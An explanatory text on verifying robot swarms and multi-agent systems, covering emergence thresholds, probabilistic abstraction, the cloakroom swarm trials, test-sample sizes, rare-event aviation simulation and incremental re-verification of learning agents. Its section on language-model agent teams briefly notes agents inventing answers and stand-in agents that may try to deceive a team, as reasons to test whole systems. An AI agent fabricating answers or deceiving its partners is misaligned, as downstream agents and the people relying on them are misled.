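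Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on the Alpha algorithm, a program for keeping a swarm together. A robot drives forward, turns round when it has too few neighbours in radio range, and makes a random quarter-turn once it has enough again. On a 5 × 5 wrap-around grid, the software found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. The check at the cutoff showed that the algorithm cannot guarantee, for any swarm of three or more robots, that every robot will be in contact again and again. A direct check of seven robots ran out of time.

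In the counterexample for three robots, two set off east and one sets off west. The robot that went west loses contact, turns round and follows the others for ever, two cells behind and at exactly the same speed. Real robots never have exactly equal speeds, so on a floor that wrapped round they would presumably meet again eventually. The proof is correct for the model, but this failure, like the perfectly aligned deadlocks on an open floor, depends on a precision that real robots lack.

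### Emergence thresholds

A designer may not mind that a property fails for three robots if it holds for every swarm of thirty or more. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), build their definition of emergence on this idea. A number t is an emergence threshold for φ in the system S if

S(t′) ⊨ φ for every t′ ≥ t.

A property is an emergent behaviour of the system if it has such a threshold. Unlike the everyday meaning of emergence, this definition doesn't require the behaviour to be hard to predict. A property that holds at every size has a threshold, so it counts as emergent. A flock that forms with ten robots but breaks up when an eleventh joins does not count, unless it forms again at some larger size and stays together at every size above that.

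The emergence identification problem is to find a threshold for a given template, environment and property, or to return 0 if there is none. Any number above a threshold is also a threshold, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio's procedure does not necessarily find the smallest.

In the model, each robot has a position on a wrap-around grid and a private state, and all the robots act at the same time. A robot's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment, and the *set* of actions that nearby robots perform. A set does not count repeats, so five neighbours performing the same action affect the robot in the same way as one. This is the main reason why adding robots beyond a certain point makes no difference.

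Larger groups may still allow longer runs, in which a robot goes round a loop 60 times, for example, rather than 40. Whether a formula can distinguish such runs depends on its temporal depth, the number of temporal operators nested inside one another. "It is always true that a searching robot eventually deposits food" has depth 2. A formula of depth d cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in how many times a cycle repeats, if the cycle repeats more than d + 1 times in both. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call two systems cycle-stuttering simulation equivalent if every run of each matches a run of the other apart from such differences. They prove that a formula of depth d is then true in both systems or false in both.

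Their procedure looks for a size from which all groups are equivalent in this sense. It builds an abstract model that tracks the m robots named in the formula and records which states the others occupy. It then lays out the runs of this model as a branching tree and cuts off each branch before any cycle has repeated d + 1 times, which makes the tree finite. The remaining task is to count the robots needed to carry out each branch. If three robots have to leave a state and the previous step brought only one into it, the procedure adds two. In symbols,

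t = m + max over branches of Σᵢ Σₗ max(0, outᵢ(l) − inᵢ(l)),

where outᵢ(l) is the least number of robots that must leave state l at step i, and inᵢ(l) is the least number that must have just arrived there.

φ then either holds for all groups of t or more robots or fails for all of them, so one ordinary model check of S(t) is enough. If φ holds in S(t), t is a threshold; otherwise, no threshold exists, because φ also fails for every larger group. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore claim that the procedure is sound (any threshold it returns is correct) and complete (it finds a threshold whenever there is one). This is compatible with the undecidability of the general problem because they restrict how robots can affect one another. The check does not cover groups smaller than t, but an engineer could in principle check each of these finitely many sizes.

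### The result for the Beta algorithm

Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply the procedure to a simplified version of the Beta algorithm, which is also meant to gather robots. When a robot loses contact with another, it turns back if fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect the lost robot. Otherwise, if its number of neighbours has just increased, it makes a random quarter-turn, and if not, it moves forward one cell. The arena has 5 × 5 cells, and the radio range is one cell in each direction, so each robot covers 9 of the 25 cells.

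The property is that every robot knows that the whole swarm will eventually become and stay connected. The calculation gives t = 16. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, which means the property fails for every swarm of 16 or more. They had not yet implemented the procedure, and they do not report running the check. It would be computationally demanding, because 16 robots can occupy 25 cells in about 2.3 × 10²² ways, not counting their directions or private states.

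They conclude that the robots will not gather in a stable cluster, but this is stronger than the formula justifies. The formula requires every possible run to reach a point after which the swarm cannot break up. One run that never reaches such a point makes the formula false, even if the swarm gathers in almost all the others.

The choice of β = 0 also makes the example less informative. The number of neighbours can never be less than zero, so if the model follows its description, no robot ever turns back for a lost neighbour, which is the main rule holding the swarm together. The example illustrates the procedure, but it is weak evidence about the Beta algorithm with a working value of β.

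### Comparing the assumptions with real robots

The threshold theorem assumes identical robots. The cloakroom robots may start out identical, but a robot with half its wheel motors broken no longer behaves like the others. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that their framework can handle several templates, so an engineer could add a template for each kind of fault. Working out how many faulty robots the swarm can tolerate would still need a separate analysis.

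A more serious difficulty is that the model lets robots share a cell. The proof relies on a larger group being able to do everything a smaller one can. This is easy in the model because an extra robot can start in the same cell as another and copy its moves, but real robots would collide. The theorem's conclusion about the Beta algorithm extends to swarms of 26 on a floor of 25 cells, where at least two robots must share a cell. If an engineer divided the 3.7-metre cloakroom arena into 5 × 5 cells, each would be 74 centimetres wide and could hold several of the 25-centimetre robots, but not an unlimited number.

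The floor also stays the same size however many robots the engineer adds. The cloakroom requirements assume at most four objects per square metre, so a real operator who wanted many more robots would need a bigger room. Results for one size of floor may not apply to another. Antuña and colleagues used a newer model of the Alpha algorithm in which robots take turns, and found that three robots always reconnect on grids of up to 4 × 4 cells but not on a 5 × 5 grid, perhaps because a small grid leaves little room to get lost. Any mistake in the model also carries over to the proof. Their model gave different answers from an earlier model of the same algorithm for some of the same settings, and they could not yet say whether either model was wrong.

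A wrap-around floor has no walls or corners, the places where a robot can trap another or block a door. An engineer could write a template that forbids robots from crossing the edge, but in this framework the radio range would still wrap around, so a robot at the left wall would detect one at the right wall.

Assuming that all robots move at the same moment also causes a problem, because two robots in neighbouring cells that drive at each other swap places in the model. Each robot has a cell to itself before and after the move, so a check for two robots in one cell would miss the head-on collision. Antuña and colleagues left simultaneous movement out of their results for this reason. Making robots take turns avoids the swap but rules out real cases in which two robots move into a gap at once.

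Grids leave out continuous motion. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* that some group behaviours may depend on it. They use hybrid automata, which combine discrete states such as "waiting" with quantities that change continuously according to differential equations. In their example, each robot has a clock that rises steadily and makes a lamp flash when it reaches a limit. Each flash advances the other robots' clocks by a fixed factor, and over time the group comes to flash together, although no robot's program refers to the group.

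Software for hybrid automata computes a region that contains every state the robots could reach, usually within a set period. If no dangerous state lies in that region, the robots are safe for that period. If one does, the robots may still be safe, because the region can also include states they could never reach. The combined model grows exponentially with the number of robots, so this approach suffers from the state explosion that parameterised methods avoid.

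### Swarms that make random choices

For many hazards, requiring that they never occur is too strict, and the engineer wants an upper limit on their probability. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) adds probabilities to the agent template. Usually one robot acts at a time, and a scheduler chooses which. The formula Pmax≤x [F p] means that the probability that p ever holds is at most x, even if the scheduler chooses the order that makes p most likely. This suits hazards because nobody can predict the order in which real robots will act.

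The abstract model again records only which states the untracked robots occupy. If the upper bound on the probability holds in this model, it holds for every group larger than the number of robots tracked, and the engineer only has to check the smallest groups separately. If the bound does not hold, the test is inconclusive, because the high probability may come from runs that the real robots could not produce.

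Lomuscio and Pirovano tested their software, PSV-CA, on robots that search for food. A resting robot leaves the nest with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. The software proved that, for any number of robots, the probability of bringing back two units of food within six steps is at most 0.5, but it could not prove that this probability is at most 0.25.

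In this model, a million robots are no faster than a few because each step is one robot's action. In a real swarm, a hundred robots can perform a hundred actions at once. The result therefore limits what the swarm can achieve in six actions, and an engineer who read it as a limit on what the swarm can do in six seconds would be badly wrong. The same mistake with a collision probability could be dangerous.

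In the abstract model for this example, a robot searched for up to three steps and food was up to three steps away. The model had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. When both maximums were raised to four steps, the software exceeded its limit of 150 seconds.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) presents a later version that allows several types of agent. One example has transmitters and jammers on four radio channels. A message gets through with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The probability of failing to deliver six messages in 45 rounds is at most 0.0026, for any number of transmitters and jammers.

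An engineer can check this figure by hand. It equals the probability of fewer than six successes in 45 attempts, with one attempt per round on a jammed channel and a 0.3 chance of success each time. With 14 messages, the largest case, the ceiling rises to 0.51. This case had over a million states, but the software finished in under five minutes.

In another example, a group becomes less reliable as it grows. Robots drive along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor whose reading may be off by up to two units in either direction, with all five possible readings equally likely. These robots stop when the reading reaches 20 and signal the robots without sensors to stop as well. At position 18, each sensor has a 20% chance of reading 20, and one such reading is enough to stop the whole group too early. The chance of a premature signal there is 20% with one sensor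 robot, but about 79% (1 − 0.8⁷) with seven. Lomuscio and Pirovano also find that the risk of stopping outside the target rises with the number of sensor robots, and their abstract model gives an upper bound of 1 on that risk.

The largest exact model in that example had seven sensor robots and 15.7 million states, and took about 16 minutes to build and check. The abstract model does not grow with the number of robots, but Lomuscio and Pirovano concede that it can grow exponentially with the number of states per robot. For a robot with 150 states, the other robots could occupy 2¹⁵⁰ − 1 different sets of states, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, which is more than the 3.3 × 10⁴³ joint states in an exact model of twenty such robots. Many of these sets may be unreachable, but the method can still fail on moderately complicated agents, even though it can handle any number of simple ones.

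### Choosing a method

The form of the requirement often determines which methods can be used. The parameterised methods above use formulas that name a fixed number of robots. The formula for "no robot enters the red zone" names one robot, and the formula for "no two robots are in the amber zone" names two. The cloakroom's limit on stationary robots cannot be written this way, because 10% of an unknown number is not a fixed number. Engineers can instead check that limit for particular swarm sizes, as the cloakroom's engineers could with a formal model built from simulation data. They can also replace it with a rule about a particular place, such as "no two robots stand still in the same doorway".

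Lomuscio and Pirovano also survey methods from outside swarm robotics. In a population protocol, agents meet in pairs and update their states until they all agree on an answer. A computer can decide whether such a protocol is correct, but an expert has to translate the system into a population protocol. Rate equations describe how the number of agents in each state changes over time, but they cannot be used to check a property of an individual agent.

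The parameterised methods for robot swarms described here need an explicit list of each agent's states, which an agent controlled by a neural network does not provide. They also fix the number of agents at the start of a run, so open systems need further methods.

| System | Suitable method | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents, always the same number | Model checking with symmetry reduction | Other numbers of agents and other sizes of floor |
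| Identical agents that share something through a controller | Cutoff | Everything beyond the sizes checked, if the search finds no cutoff |
| Many identical agents that react to their neighbours on a fixed floor | Emergence threshold | The smallest sufficient number, larger floors, and robots that cannot share a cell |
| A few types of simple agent that make random choices | Probabilistic counter abstraction | Everything beyond the sizes checked, if the abstract test fails; limits in seconds if a step is one agent's action |
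| Agents that meet in pairs and must agree on an answer | Population protocol | How long agreement takes |
| A few robots whose exact motion matters | Hybrid automata | Other numbers of robots, and usually anything after the time limit |
| Very large groups in which only overall numbers matter | Rate equations | What any individual agent does |

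## Testing the group in simulation and physical trials

The proofs above apply to models in which robots can share a cell, or drive off one edge of the floor and reappear at the other. Engineers have to run the group to find out how it behaves with friction, poor sensors and real walls. They usually start with a fast simulation that leaves out most of the physics, so they can do thousands of runs. They then move to a detailed simulation with friction, collisions and sensor noise, and finally to real machines. Each run takes more resources than at the previous stage, so they do fewer runs as realism increases.

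Engineers can also use each level to check the one before it. If the group keeps a rule in the fast simulation but breaks it in the detailed one, the fast simulation probably leaves out something that matters, and engineers need to identify it before they rely on thousands of fast runs. When real robots do something that neither simulation predicted, engineers can add the missing cause to both and use the fast one to estimate how often the behaviour will occur.

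### The cloakroom trials

Abeywickrama and colleagues tested the cloakroom swarm at all of these levels in their 2024 study. In each 200-second trial, five robots started at random positions in the delivery area along one wall of the arena and searched for three carriers in fixed positions. The fire exit was on the far side.

The team ran 1,000 trials in the fast, low-fidelity simulator. Its robots pick a new random direction every 0.4 seconds, recognise objects without error and keep an extra 5 centimetres from obstacles to prevent collisions. Carriers disappear once delivered. The team also ran 10 trials in the high-fidelity simulator, where delivered carriers stay on the floor, objects have friction and can collide, and the robots run the same code as the physical ones. In five trials with physical robots, an external camera system recorded the robots' positions. Tape on the floor marked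 the zones for human observers, but the robots did not react to it.

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level. The average times were:

| Situation during a 200-second trial | High-fidelity simulation (10 trials) | Physical robots (5 trials) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |

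In a formal model the team built from the low-fidelity data, a robot is in the red zone for 14 of the 200 one-second steps, or 7% of the time. The share of time with a robot in front of the exit rose from 7% to 23% and then to 37% as the tests became more realistic. The rule fails at every level, but an engineer who judged the size of the problem from either simulator would have underestimated it.

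Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected differences because the random walk, the collision avoidance and the robots' estimates of their own position work differently at different levels, and small inaccuracies add up over a run. They suggest that the gap might shrink with many more trials, but physical trials cost too much to test this. Averages of 10 and five trials also make it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. Counting seconds makes the samples look bigger than they are, because a robot that wanders into a corner tends to stay there for a while, so 200 successive seconds contain far less information than 200 independent observations.

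The physical measurements also have errors, because the cameras sometimes lost a robot, for example when it was underneath a carrier. They provided positions for between 79% and 90% of the recorded time, excluding gaps of less than a second, and one robot was missing for 22.8 seconds. The team used the nearest available reading for each second, so a robot lost near the exit could wrongly count as inside or outside the zone for much of the gap.

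One simulated figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. The team says it counted a robot in the red zone as in the amber zone too, so the total amber time should be at least as long as the red time. But in the high-fidelity simulation, the two amber figures add up to only 42 seconds, while the red figure is 46 seconds. The team may not have used the same counting method for every figure.

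### A formal model built from averages

Abeywickrama and colleagues also used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to check about 55 properties of models built from the simulation data. To build each model, they averaged the data over all the trials at one level and took one sample per second. They calculated the probability that a robot was in each state, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, and sorted these probabilities into five bands of equal width. Each model also records whether robots are in the coloured zones.

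PRISM calculated, for instance, how likely a robot is to enter the red zone within a given time, and produced a trace in which this happens at step 11. It also showed that robots in the low-fidelity simulation avoided things more often than they searched, lifted or delivered. The team worries that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving without getting anything done, and plans to put random time limits on avoidance.

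These checks resemble the proofs by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, but those proofs start from the rules that each robot follows, whereas the cloakroom model summarises a set of recorded runs. PRISM checks everything in the summary, but it cannot find behaviour that never occurred in the runs. The results also do not prove anything about the robots' code, because a completely different program that produced the same averages would have led to the same results.

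Averaging can also remove the information needed to check a safety rule. Suppose the amber zone contains one robot on average at a certain moment. There may be one robot there in every trial, which the rule permits, or two in half the trials, which breaks the rule, and none in the rest. The five levels also hide differences. If they divide the range from 0 to 1 evenly, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.19 fall into the same level.

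The model still helps the team notice patterns, such as the excess of avoidance, that are hard to see in 1,000 separate recordings. But if the team installs a beacon at the exit and then finds, using PRISM, that no robot enters the red zone, they will have learned only that the zone stayed empty in the averaged data.

### How many runs are enough

Five physical trials were enough to show that the swarm fails, because one robot in the red zone disproves "never". Showing that a repaired swarm keeps the rule takes far more. Let p be the chance of a violation in one run. If the runs are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that p is no higher than the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

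(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n. If the team repaired the swarm and repeated all the trials without a violation, the physical trials alone could not rule out a failure rate of almost one half. The 1,000 fast runs would give a much lower limit, but only for the simulated swarm.

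Even a 0.3% chance of a violation in each 200-second period gives about a 28% chance of at least one violation during a six-hour event, which contains 108 such periods. This calculation assumes that every period starts as the trials did, with all the robots in the delivery area and three carriers to collect. Late in a real event, there may be hundreds of stored jackets and several robots with low batteries. If robots slowly accumulate near the exit over an hour, 200-second trials will not show it, however many are run.

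The formula also holds only if the test conditions resemble those in service. The trials varied only the robots' starting positions and random movements. In their 2023 paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues ask for more variety, including simulations with communication faults, slopes and several environments, and want testers to justify the number of runs for each condition. The total number of runs needed rises quickly as conditions are added. If an engineer divides 1,000 clean runs equally among ten conditions, the limit for each condition is about 3%, compared with 0.3% for all the runs together.

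Testers can apply the same reasoning to any property that a computer can check on a recorded run, including the temporal-logic formulas described above. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) combines agent-based simulation with statistical verification in this way to estimate how likely an emergent behaviour is, using a robot swarm as an example. By a general inequality, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A larger swarm makes each run take longer but does not require more runs, so the method largely avoids state explosion. However, it gives an estimate with a margin of error rather than a proof.

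### Testing for a 0.1% increase

The amount of testing needed for the cloakroom's collision requirements depends heavily on how each limit is worded. One limit is fewer than one high-speed collision a day, which can be read as a long-run average. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of one a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−T), which falls to 5% after three days. Three days without a collision are therefore enough to show, with about 95% confidence, that this limit is met. The 1,000 low-fidelity trials add up to 2.3 days, but they are poor evidence about collisions because the simulator is designed to keep the robots apart. The five physical trials add up to less than 17 minutes.

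The next requirement allows less than 0.1% more collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. To test it, an engineer has to compare days with the fault and days without it. Suppose that

- collisions are independent and happen once a day on average without faults;
- the fault in fact makes no difference;
- the test may wrongly accept a swarm that is exactly at the 0.1% limit 5% of the time;
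- the test should accept the harmless fault 80% of the time.

The number of days needed in each condition is then

T = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.001² ≈ 12.4 million.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and the factor of 2 is there because both counts vary by chance. The engineer would need about 34,000 years of operation with the fault and as long again without it. At the earlier figure of two million collisions, a 0.1% difference is as large as the typical chance variation, and a reliable test needs about six times as many collisions. One collision a day is the highest rate the requirement allows. With one every ten days, the engineer would need 124 million days per condition.

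A thousand processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate 12.4 million days of the cloakroom in less than two weeks. But the result would be little evidence about real robots, because the high-fidelity simulator was wrong by a factor of at least 1.6 on every fire-exit time. Some errors would affect both conditions equally and cancel out, but nobody could show that they cancel to within a tenth of a percent.

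A looser limit would require far less testing. Under the same assumptions, showing that collisions rise by less than 10% takes about 1,400 days per condition, while showing that they rise by less than 50% takes about 80. A fast simulator could run those 80 days, and a large fleet could collect 80 days of real operation in a reasonable time.

### Collisions too rare to wait for

This problem is extreme in aviation. According to Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, pilots and controllers take 10 to 100 actions per flight hour. An incident happens about once in 10,000 flight hours, an accident about once in ten million, and a mid-air collision about once in a billion. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation runs a model N times with different random events, counts the crashes C and estimates the risk per run as C/N. Observing even ten mid-air collisions this way would take about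 ten billion simulated flight hours.

Simulating the agents together is still worthwhile, because interactions can cancel the benefit of a safety device. Blom and colleagues describe a proposal to let aircraft cross a runway that others were using for take-off, with an alarm to warn the controller if two aircraft were about to use the runway at once. Fault trees and event trees, which trace causes and consequences on paper, suggested that the alarm would reduce the risk significantly. In a Monte Carlo simulation of the pilots, the controller and the equipment, the alarm made little difference. A pilot had usually noticed the conflict and begun to deal with it before the controller could pass on the warning. When no pilot had noticed, the warning often came too late or someone reacted badly.

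Researchers divide the path to a collision into stages so that they can study events too rare for ordinary simulation to reach. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road that both decide to move into the same gap in the middle lane. One car receives information about the other, calculates the time to a collision and either continues or returns to its lane. The method is intended to estimate collision probabilities below 10⁻⁷.

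The engineer chooses a series of increasingly dangerous conditions D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ, such as ever smaller distances between the cars, where Dₘ is the collision. Nothing can reach one condition without passing through those before it, so

P(collision) = P(D₁) × P(D₂ given D₁) × … × P(Dₘ given Dₘ₋₁).

Each factor is much larger than the product and therefore much easier to estimate. If 70 of 1,000 runs reach D₁, the estimate for this stage is 7%. The program drops the other 930 runs and gets back to 1,000 by making 14 copies of each of the 70, plus 20 more copies of runs picked at random from the 70. Each copy continues from the state in which its original reached D₁, but with different random events, so the copies diverge. The program counts how many reach D₂ and repeats the process for each later stage. If one run in ten succeeds at each of seven stages, 7,000 partial runs are enough to estimate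 a probability of one in ten million. Ordinary simulation would need ten million complete runs to produce one collision on average.

A copy must contain everything that can affect what happens next. For a swarm, this includes every robot's position and internal state, any timers and any messages in transit. Blom and colleagues mention a 2006 proof that the method gives the right answer on average if, among other conditions, the future depends only on the copied state.

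The method can still miss a rare cause. Suppose most collisions follow a radio failure that occurs in one run in a million. A batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include that failure, so the estimate will cover only the risk of collisions with working radios. One solution is to simulate runs with a failed radio separately and multiply the resulting risk by the probability of the failure. Blom and colleagues include such conditional simulation among their methods.

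Reported results cover a design in which pilots use onboard equipment to keep their own aircraft apart instead of following a controller's instructions. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether this could work in dense traffic. Successful trials with pilots in simulators had not settled the question because such trials are far too short to contain a collision. Every aircraft broadcasts its planned route, and the aircraft revise their plans until none conflict. If a conflict remains, a second, tactical layer makes short-term course changes.

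The simulation had three times the traffic of a busy day in 2005. The planned routes kept aircraft 5 nautical miles apart with no extra margin. Almost all the reduction in risk came between 5.3 and 4.3 nautical miles, where the tactical layer separated the aircraft. The risk hardly fell between 4.3 and about 1 nautical mile. The remaining risk depended on the reliability of the supporting equipment, so better manoeuvres would not have reduced it much.

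When the researchers repeated the simulation with a faulty planning layer, the steep fall disappeared. The tactical layer works so well only because the aircraft have already resolved most of their conflicts, which a test of that layer alone could not have shown. Doubling the traffic again, to six times the 2005 level, caused no sudden breakdown. Wind forecast errors of up to 30 metres per second weakened the result slightly.

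Blom and colleagues conclude that these findings clearly support letting pilots keep their own aircraft separated from others. The simulation covered only two of the design's four layers. Its airspace wrapped round at the edges so that a few aircraft could represent dense traffic, like the grids in the swarm proofs. Their conclusion also depends on how well the simulated pilots and equipment match real ones.

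### Arguing that a simulation is valid

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly write in Stepney, Polack and Welch's *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* that even if engineers could convert a model into a program without errors, they could not assume that the program represents reality. Engineers who use a simulation as evidence of safety, and not just to look for hazards, therefore need to know how much it may differ from reality.

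Blom and colleagues describe a way to work this out. Analysts first list the differences between the simulation and reality, which fall into four groups. All four appear in the cloakroom's low-fidelity simulator:

| Type of difference | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Wrong values | The robots recognise every object without error |
| Wrong structure | Delivered carriers disappear instead of staying on the floor |
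| Missing hazards | There are no people |
| Different operation | Robots collect three carriers in 200 seconds, instead of working through an evening |

For each wrong value, the analysts estimate its error and run extra simulations to measure how strongly the value affects the risk. Suppose real robots need 20% more distance to stop than simulated ones, and a 1% increase in stopping distance raises the collision rate by about 1.5%. The real collision rate is then about 1.2^1.5 = 1.31 times the simulated one. For the other differences, the analysts estimate how likely each one is to apply and how much it would change the risk if it does. Finally, they combine all the effects into a corrected risk with a margin of uncertainty.

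This procedure replaces the question of whether the simulation is valid with a list of differences that others can examine and challenge. Many entries, especially those for missing hazards, are still expert guesses, and the list can't include differences that nobody has noticed. Reviewers should therefore start by looking for what has been left out.

Air traffic simulations most need to include what each agent believes about the others. Blom and colleagues cite a study of which parts of a model are needed to represent known hazards. Differences between agents' beliefs came first, at 41.4%, ahead of technical failures and settings at 19.9%. For example, a controller tells a pilot to climb to 31,000 feet, but the pilot hears 32,000 and enters that into the aircraft's computer. The controller may already have sent another aircraft to 32,000 feet. Nobody notices until the first aircraft fails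 to level off, which leaves little time to act. A simulation in which every agent has the correct information cannot produce this accident.

Simulations of swarms often leave out differences between robots. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, points out that no two robots are identical, because calibration, battery charge, sensor drift and manufacturing tolerances all affect how they sense and move. These differences may help a group by breaking the symmetry that keeps two robots facing each other in a corridor, but one slow robot may hold up all those behind it. Engineers can simulate the differences by giving each robot a slightly different speed and sensor error, preferably based on measurements of the real robots. Hunt proposes designing the differences deliberately and then testing them in steps, from calibrating single characteristics to rehearsing the whole mission.

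In the same 2008 volume, Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling recommend checking each agent formally and then refining the model of the group until it behaves as expected. This is a sensible way to find programming mistakes. However, if engineers keep adjusting a simulation until it matches their expectations, the match is no longer evidence that those expectations were right. They may even remove a surprising behaviour that the real group would have shown.

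The usual remedy is to keep some data back. The cloakroom team could adjust the high-fidelity simulator until it gives 73 seconds in the red zone, then use it to predict what seven robots will do with the carriers in new places. If physical trials confirm the prediction, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator in other untried arrangements. If it can only reproduce the trials used to adjust it, they have learned very little about its accuracy elsewhere.

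Agreement between different kinds of evidence is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. To argue that artificial platelets will not damage the kidneys, Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly suggest combining theory, simulation, animal tests and clinical trials. Each could be wrong, but probably for different reasons. The cloakroom's simulations and physical trials are less independent. They all used five robots, the same arena and the same carrier positions, so their agreement provides no evidence about a different room.

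### Teams of language-model agents

Developers often test a language-model agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. The results do not carry over to a team, partly because the agent receives different inputs in a team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that these agents sometimes invent answers, misjudge their own confidence and react to small changes in the wording of a request. A test of one agent counts an invented answer as a single error, but in a team the next agent may accept it as fact and act on it, and later agents may never see where it came from.

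Errors can also build up. If ten agents each do one step of a job correctly 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming their errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A reviewing agent may catch some errors, but it is hard to calculate how many by testing each agent separately. If the reviewer uses the same model as the agent it checks, it may overlook the same mistakes. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if they miss the same ones. Finding the actual rate requires testing the two together.

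The 2025 emergency-vehicle experiment by Hammond and colleagues is a small whole-system test of this kind. Two models trained on conflicting driving conventions did worse together than the base models. Each pair was run 40 times, which is enough to show that the difference is not due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates are about 62% to 89% for the specialised pair and about 1% to 17% for the base models.

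Testers can easily overestimate how much evidence they have about a team of language models. If a team completes 20 tasks 50 times each, the 1,000 successful runs show how consistently it handles those 20 tasks. For predicting how it will handle a new task, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,000. Treating the runs as 1,000 independent tests would wrongly limit the team's failure rate to 0.3%. Even if the 20 tasks were chosen at random from the team's future work, the results would only limit the share of tasks it cannot handle reliably to about 14%.

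In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps in method that researchers and standards bodies need to close. They also show that teams are harder to test when no single organisation controls all the agents and can run the complete team in a test environment. This happens when agents from several organisations work together under shared rules, or encounter unfamiliar agents on the open internet.

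An organisation in that position can build stand-ins for the other agents, for example by instructing publicly available models to act as suppliers or customers. Its test is then a simulation, with the same validity problems as the cloakroom simulation. The stand-ins may be more polite, more competent or more alike than the agents the team will meet. The organisation can check for this by comparing the stand-ins with records of real exchanges. It can also include some that make mistakes, stop answering or try to deceive the team.

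## Verifying agents that learn and reorganise

When an agent learns, it is no longer the version that engineers tested, and it changes the conditions in which its partner agents operate, so checking each update separately is not enough.

Two updates can each pass their tests and still fail together. Suppose two robots face each other at opposite ends of a passage with room for one, and both have learned to wait. They never collide, but neither gets through. Robot A's developers write an update that makes it go first, and it passes a test with the current robot B, which waits. Robot B's developers do the same with the current robot A. Both teams install their updates overnight without anyone having tested the two new versions together, and in the morning the robots meet in the middle of the passage. A fleet of 20 robots that may each run the old or the new version has 2²⁰ possible combinations,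 more than a million.

### Which changes need a new check

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) looks for changes that an agent can make without being verified again. Each agent follows an explicit plan, which is a list of states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", with transitions between them. Each transition has a condition specifying which actions of the agent and its partners trigger it. In the main example, one rover collects samples on another planet, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander must eventually receive something. Before launch, a model checker combines the three plans into one and verifies that the result meets both requirements. The agents then learn by making small edits to their plans, one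 agent at a time.

Write L(S) for the set of all runs that a plan S allows. S meets a requirement if every run in L(S) meets it. When an agent removes a transition or narrows its condition, the new plan S′ allows no run that the old one did not:

L(S′) ⊆ L(S).

If an agent only removes steps from a verified plan, every remaining run already met the requirement, so the plan does not need to be checked again. This holds even if the agent removes a step that led from a handover to the required response, because the runs that used that step are removed too. However, a plan with no runs left meets every requirement, so the learning program must also ensure that the plan still allows the agent to do something. Gordon leaves an efficient method for that to later work.

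Adding a transition or widening a condition can introduce new runs, so it needs a new check. Whether an agent can safely move a condition from one transition to another depends on the requirement and on whether the agents share a plan:

| Edit | All agents follow one shared plan | Each agent has its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or narrow its condition | Safe for every requirement | Safe for every requirement |
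| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or stay in that state instead of leaving it | Safe for "this never happens"; check again for "this is always followed by that" | Check again |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Check again | Check again |

The lander shows why separate plans weaken the guarantee. Originally, it switches from transmitting to receiving when the second rover picks up samples. If it learns to stay in the transmitting state instead, the second rover can move on to delivering while the lander is still transmitting, which the first requirement forbids. The change looks harmless when the lander is considered alone, since it was already in that state.

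For the edits that need a new check, Gordon saves time by starting the search at the edit. If the previous plan was correct, any new violation must pass through the changed transition. The program therefore takes the previously reached joint states that contain the changed state, follows the changed transition, and searches from there.

The experiments used three agents with randomly generated plans of up to 45 states each, or up to 91,125 joint states. After a random edit to one agent's plan, rebuilding the combined plan and checking a "never" requirement from scratch took 0.40 seconds on average. The incremental method took about 0.001 seconds, roughly 350 times less. For requirements that one event always follow another, the time fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds. The experiments ran on an old Sun workstation, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

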